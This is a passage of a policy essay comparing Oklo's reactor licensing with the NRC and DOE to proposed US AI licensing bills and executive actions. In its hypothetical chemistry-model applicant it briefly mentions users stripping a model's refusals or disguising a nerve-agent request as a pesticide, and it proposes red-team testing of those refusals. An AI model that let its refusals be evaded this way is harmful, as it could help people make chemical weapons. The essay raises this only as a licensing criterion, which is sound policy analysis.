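Oklo went back to pre-application talks and changed its reactor. The new Aurora would produce 75 megawatts of electricity, 50 times as much as the 2020 design, and use liquid sodium instead of heat pipes to cool the core. These changes remove much of the old safety argument. The heat that fuel gives off after shutdown rises roughly in proportion to a reactor's power, so Oklo can no longer rely on a few tens of tons of metal to absorb it. Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water, creating the risk of accidents that the heat-pipe design had largely avoided.

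This time Oklo let the NRC review a draft of the first phase of its new combined license application before submitting it. In July 2025 Oklo announced that this readiness assessment had found no significant gaps that would hinder acceptance. Oklo also wrote a narrower topical report on Aurora's main design criteria, which the NRC approved in April 2026 (Oklo, *Principal Design Criteria for the Aurora Powerhouse*, 2026). The approval suggests that the company had learned how to write for its reviewers, though setting design criteria is easier than proving that a reactor meets them.

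Oklo's route to approval changed in August 2025, when the Department of Energy (DOE) chose three of its projects for the Reactor Pilot Program, which offers developers authorization by the department instead of the NRC. Oklo broke ground for Aurora in Idaho the next month. In June 2026 the department approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis, which covers hazards and accidents, safety controls and Oklo's design commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). The NRC had found the 2020 application lacking on these subjects, but the new analysis is preliminary and concerns a different reactor from the one in that application.

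Oklo will still need an NRC license to run Aurora commercially. The NRC's *Summary Report on Pre-Phase 2 Combined License Application Submittal Regulatory Audit* (June 2026) covers an audit of material for the second phase of a combined license application, conducted before Oklo submitted it. As of December 2026, Oklo's web page *Regulatory* lists a DOE authorization in progress for Aurora, which Oklo means to convert into an NRC commercial license, but no combined license application under NRC review. Nuclear News' *Oklo provides updates on DOE, NRC approvals* (2026) reports that an Oklo subsidiary, Atomic Alchemy, has sent the NRC the first part of a construction application for a separate reactor to make isotopes.

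Oklo's Groves test reactor in Texas first sustained a chain reaction in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking, and the Department of Energy cleared it for unrestricted operations in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). The case has little in common with the Aurora application. Groves is a low-power reactor meant to prepare for making isotopes, and the department authorized it for research and demonstration. Its startup does not supply the evidence that was missing about the 2020 Aurora, so it does not prove that the NRC was wrong in 2022, though supporters might take it that way.

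Groves shows that Oklo can build a reactor and satisfy an official safety review. The pilot program also gives the critics some support, because four other companies started small reactors through it between early June and July 4, 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026). Their speed suggests that the ordinary route had been holding some newcomers back. It does not show how much of the time they saved came from avoiding unnecessary delay, because a test reactor is easier to justify than a commercial plant meant to run for decades.

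### Reforms and the risk of overcorrection

Congress and the president have since tried to reduce each of these obstacles. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordered a complete revision of the NRC's rules. Part 53 is meant to be an optional set of rules that does not assume a water-cooled reactor. Nordhaus complained in 2023 that the staff's draft kept much of the old approach and that most developers were reluctant to use it. None of the approvals in the table relied on Part 53, so the older rules were evidently workable for companies that had the resources to follow them.

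The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credited "the new NRC" with meeting the 18-month schedule for Long Mott. X-energy's chief executive praised the agency's work and reforms that Congress had passed over the previous six years. X-energy also made the review easier by using the Licensing Modernization Project, the industry method that Oklo had tried and dropped.

An 18-month deadline gives staff more reason to refuse to review an unusual application, or to approve one with questions still open. A reader of Slow Boring passed on a theory from the nuclear commentator Rod Adams that the NRC denied Oklo's application in order to restart a three-year clock. Nothing in the NRC's letters supports this, and the gaps in the application are enough to explain the denial.

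The second possibility worries critics of the reforms more. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when Trump signed the order that it would weaken independent oversight and put the public at risk. The Department of Energy's new role raises a similar concern, because the department promotes and funds advanced reactors and now also decides whether some of them are safe enough to start. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because of a similar double role. The White House set July 4, 2026 as the target for starting three reactors, a date with no technical significance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also used to sit on Oklo's board. These facts give outsiders less reason to trust the department's safety reviews, though they don't show that the reviews were poor.

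Much will depend on how the NRC uses the department's work. Since October 2026, NRC rules have let companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from the department's demonstration projects, while the NRC judges the commercial plant's safety independently. This could avoid much duplicated work without lowering the standard of proof. The arrangement will work only if the NRC, which has been losing staff, keeps enough engineers to find the gaps in an analysis that another agency has already approved.

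## The argument from Oklo to AI licensing

Under a licensing system for advanced AI, a company would need government permission to train or release a powerful model. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said at the same hearing that AI needed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before they go on sale. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but accepted that AI needed standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

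Altman was also Oklo's chair at the time, and remained so until April 2025. He had invested in the company after its founders went through Y Combinator in 2014. Dalton (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* that he left to avoid a conflict of interest before OpenAI and Oklo discussed a deal for electricity. Altman therefore asked for an AI licensing agency 16 months after the NRC denied Oklo's application. This fits the suspicion that licensing suits established companies, since OpenAI was a leader in its industry while Oklo was a newcomer to its own. But he may simply have thought both technologies were dangerous enough to need a license.

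### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and provide whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and the model itself. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

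The bill sets no minimum score for models, so a company that cooperated could release a model that tested badly. But it sets no limit on the department's requests and no date by which testing must end. A developer could be held up much as Oklo was, over missing information rather than a finding of danger. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements.

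Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins 2026) describes a permit system that would also cover development and let the head of the agency keep adjusting the definition of "advanced". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors'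 account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Other plans give the government less control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

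Meanwhile, the Trump administration has gained some control over AI releases without a licensing law. Officials considered a mandatory license like the FDA's, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but a June 2026 executive order instead set up a voluntary program to test models for dangerous hacking abilities. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) notes that the order bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Also in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, run in near-total secrecy.

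### Who draws the lesson

Commentators who name the Oklo denial, such as Yglesias in Slow Boring, Bryce, Nucleation Capital and the DC Journal, are mostly writing about nuclear power. Opponents of AI licensing usually argue against precaution in general. Law & Liberty calls a license for AI projects "a bureaucratic instantiation of the precautionary principle", and the R Street Institute cites its scholar Adam Thierer, who thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

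Published texts that argue step by step from the Oklo denial to a conclusion about AI licensing are very hard to find, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to reconstruct it first. In podcasts and online discussions, people use a shorter analogy, saying that regulation crippled nuclear power and so could cripple AI.

The investor Salen Churi is the clearest personal link between the two debates. He co-founded Trust Ventures, a firm with backing from the Koch family that looks for startups with regulatory problems and tries to solve those problems through lawsuits, advocacy and political influence. Oklo was its first big investment, in 2018. Churi wanted the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, to be "the lobbyist for companies that don't exist yet". He told Riley that he got the idea for the institute while watching a congressional hearing on AI regulation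 in May 2023. Altman testified that month, though Riley does not say which hearing Churi saw.

The institute then campaigned against the NRC. Its chief economist urged Utah to join a lawsuit that sought to move oversight of small reactors from the agency to the states. It also published a flattering video about Oklo's founders without disclosing Churi's role. Trust Ventures still holds a stake in Oklo, which Churi said had grown more than 100-fold in value. The stake gives him a financial reason to want weaker nuclear regulation, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. In his account, a debate about AI led to a campaign about nuclear power, which is the reverse of drawing a lesson for AI from Oklo.

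Chilson and Smith (2025), two of the institute's staff, covered both subjects in *Comment on Request for Information*, a March 2025 submission to the White House. They asked for AI rules that would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" and would regulate uses of AI rather than models. They also complained that Vogtle's new reactors took 14 years and more than $30 billion to permit and build, while a Connecticut nuclear plant took five years and $1 billion in the 1960s. They urged the government to settle the lawsuit against the NRC in the plaintiffs' favor.

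Chilson and Smith connect nuclear regulation to AI because more reactors could power more data centers. They don't mention Oklo or use the NRC as a warning about AI licensing. They mainly criticize the NRC's radiation rules, which assume that every dose carries some risk and require companies to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The gaps that stopped Oklo's application did not involve those rules.

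### The argument in four premises

A full version of the argument would run as follows:

1. The NRC's process, rather than Oklo's application, caused the denial.
2. The process failed because it required approval in advance and put no limit on the proof that an applicant might have to supply.
3. Licensing for advanced AI would work in the same way.
4. It would therefore shut out newcomers, at a cost greater than its benefit to safety.

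The NRC told Oklo in its letters what was missing, which conflicts with the claim that the process caused the denial. A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that the staff never said how much evidence would be enough, and so made failure more likely. That is true, but it is a better argument for clearer license requirements than for having no license.

The second premise combines approval in advance with unlimited demands for proof. Approval in advance cannot fully explain Oklo's denial, because the NRC granted permits to Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy. A defender could fairly reply that those companies had the money to find out what the staff wanted, while Oklo was a small startup, but that would make the unlimited demands the problem rather than approval in advance. Drivers also need approval in advance, and the driving test keeps out few competent ones because they know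 beforehand what the examiner will check.

### Would AI licensing work the same way?

Only some of the proposals would share these features. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest, since developers would need approval under criteria that a new agency would still have to write. The House draft does not require government approval. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes open-ended requests for information but sets no standard for passing.

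That bill would also spare most small companies that train their own models. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Oklo had raised more than $25 million when the NRC denied its application, so an AI company with similar funds could not train a model the bill would cover. The NRC had no such exemption for Oklo, which needed the same kind of license for a 1.5-megawatt reactor as a utility needs for an 1,100-megawatt one.

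The protection is incomplete, however. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a small company could fall under it by adapting someone else's large model. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and the department can change the threshold only with Congress's approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests basing the rules on the developer instead, for example on how much it spends. That would protect small companies more reliably, but it would miss one that built a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, but it would also cover other newcomers.

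Other differences make a deadlock more likely for AI. When NRC staff asked Oklo for a systematic search for possible accidents, they could name several accepted ways to do one. AI has fewer accepted methods. Carpenter (2024) argues that a simple version of FDA-style approval would fit the most advanced models poorly, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. Koonin doubts that safety tests before release would work, because models have many uses and change quickly. Licensing before training would be harder still because, as Law & Liberty points out, developers often cannot know what a model will be able to do until they have made it.

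AI developers can run a trained model thousands of times in a closed environment before anyone else uses it, whereas Oklo had to argue about a reactor it had not built. This advantage favors licensing at release over licensing before training, though tests can still miss what users will discover.

### Would the cost exceed the benefit?

The Oklo case gives a rough idea of how much licensing friction can burden one company, but not of the accidents that licensing prevents, because the NRC never decided whether Aurora was safe. It therefore cannot show that the burden outweighed the benefit. Law & Liberty replies that precaution gives too little weight to the innovations it stops. This is a real problem, since nobody can count the products that never appear. But an argument against licensing also has to allow for the accidents that licensing prevents, which nobody can count either.

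Because AI models are easy to copy, a check before release may be worth more for AI than for reactors. Inspectors can shut down a faulty reactor, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But Koonin stresses that developers in many countries can build capable models, so American rules might hold back American companies without keeping dangerous abilities out of the world. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose factories and materials inspectors can find, rather than with the reactors that the NRC licenses. His argument is strongest against rules meant to stop a capability from existing anywhere, and weaker against rules meant to make American companies test what they sell.

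A license also gives officials power over a company's revenue. The James Madison Institute warns that China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement and became a licensing system because regulators withheld approval until models met political as well as safety demands. The Center for American Progress describes secrecy in Washington, which creates a similar danger. Oklo at least got written reasons and a right to a hearing. If the real alternative to a licensing law is informal control by the White House, newcomers might be better off with the law.

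*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while the government builds the capacity to regulate competently later. This would lower the risk that an agency demands evidence without knowing what evidence it needs, as long as the dangers do not arrive before that capacity is built.

### The case for making developers supply the evidence

People who study nuclear safety can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra argued for strict nuclear licensing in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Their report concerns efforts to speed up reactor approvals to power data centers, not licenses for AI. They argue that licensing exists "to reason and understand the safety of the plant" and to explain why it is safe. They therefore oppose using AI to write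 license applications, since a company that generates the documents automatically may skip the thinking they are supposed to record.

On this view, the NRC was right to keep asking Oklo how it had searched for possible accidents. That search was the main safety work, and a company that had not done it did not yet know whether its reactor was safe. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that called its model harmless without looking for ways it could do harm.

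Guerra and Khlaaf's history of the field also shows that good methods take a long time to develop. In 1975 the NRC published the first large study to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics found serious gaps in the study, including its neglect of earthquakes and aging equipment, and the agency backed away from it in 1979. Then the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, of a type that the study had rated among the most probable. The accident revived the method and showed that engineers had to account for human error. If AI safety is at a similar stage, regulators will have to ask for evidence before anyone agrees on how to produce it. Guerra and Khlaaf explain well why developers should supply evidence, but a startup also needs to know how much is enough.

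Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* argues more broadly that independent regulation arose from past failures and that loosening oversight of AI and nuclear power together multiplies the risks. It accepts that some reviews should be faster, so its argument is compatible with licensing under better procedures than those Oklo faced.

### A hypothetical AI applicant

A hypothetical company has 15 employees, $5 million in the bank and costs of $250,000 a month. It has adapted a large, freely downloadable model to plan experiments for chemistry laboratories. A licensing agency asks the company to identify the model's maximum credible accident.

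The company answers that the worst plausible outcome is a ruined experiment, because the model refuses to help with toxic or explosive substances. The reviewers ask how the company looked for worse outcomes, and whether its answer depends on the refusals. It does, because if a user can remove the refusals, or pass off a nerve agent as a pesticide, the worst accident involves a chemical weapon. That makes the refusals safety equipment, like a shutdown rod that has to drop into a reactor core. The company sends a paper about its general approach to testing, and the reviewers ask for specifics. The company runs out of money after 20 months, two months less than Oklo waited for its denial.

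Published completeness criteria would change the start of this story. For a chemistry model, the agency could require:

- results on a fixed set of dangerous requests;
- a report from outside testers who had spent a set number of hours trying to defeat the refusals;
- the same tests with the refusals removed;
- a list of the laboratory equipment that the model can control.

The company could then estimate the cost of this work before applying. The NRC instead accepted Oklo's application first and left the gaps and the schedule for later, as World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* describes. The criteria would determine only whether the company's application was complete, and the reviewers could still conclude that the model was too dangerous.

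Early consultation would help if it produced a written agreement on methods. Oklo had more than three years of talks before it applied, but they did not prevent the dispute. In the example, the reviewers would tell the company at the start that they count the model's refusals as safety equipment. The company might then decide to keep the model on its own servers, where customers could not remove the refusals. The agency would reopen the agreement only if the model changed or someone found a new danger.

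A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which a developer could release its model if government evaluators finished late, and warns that the check would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. If lateness counted as a refusal, a slow agency could block a company without giving a reason. Guerra and Khlaaf criticize the NRC's 18-month limit because it applies even to designs with no safety record. The agency in the example could count its time from the date the application was complete. If it missed the deadline, it would have to issue a limited permit or state in writing which finding prevented one.

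Staged permits would let the company earn money while it collected evidence. It might first serve 20 laboratories from its own servers for six months and record what users asked for. If the results were good, it could sell more widely. Permission to publish the model for download would come last, because the company could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. Chilson and Smith, who want AI rules that don't require prior permission, also favor a federal "sandbox" that gives companies temporary relief from existing rules. Limited trials might therefore appeal to both sides.

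With these changes, the company might have its first permit within six months. If outside testers got instructions for making a nerve agent in an afternoon, the regulator would still refuse the permit, but the company would know why and have most of its money left to fix the problem.
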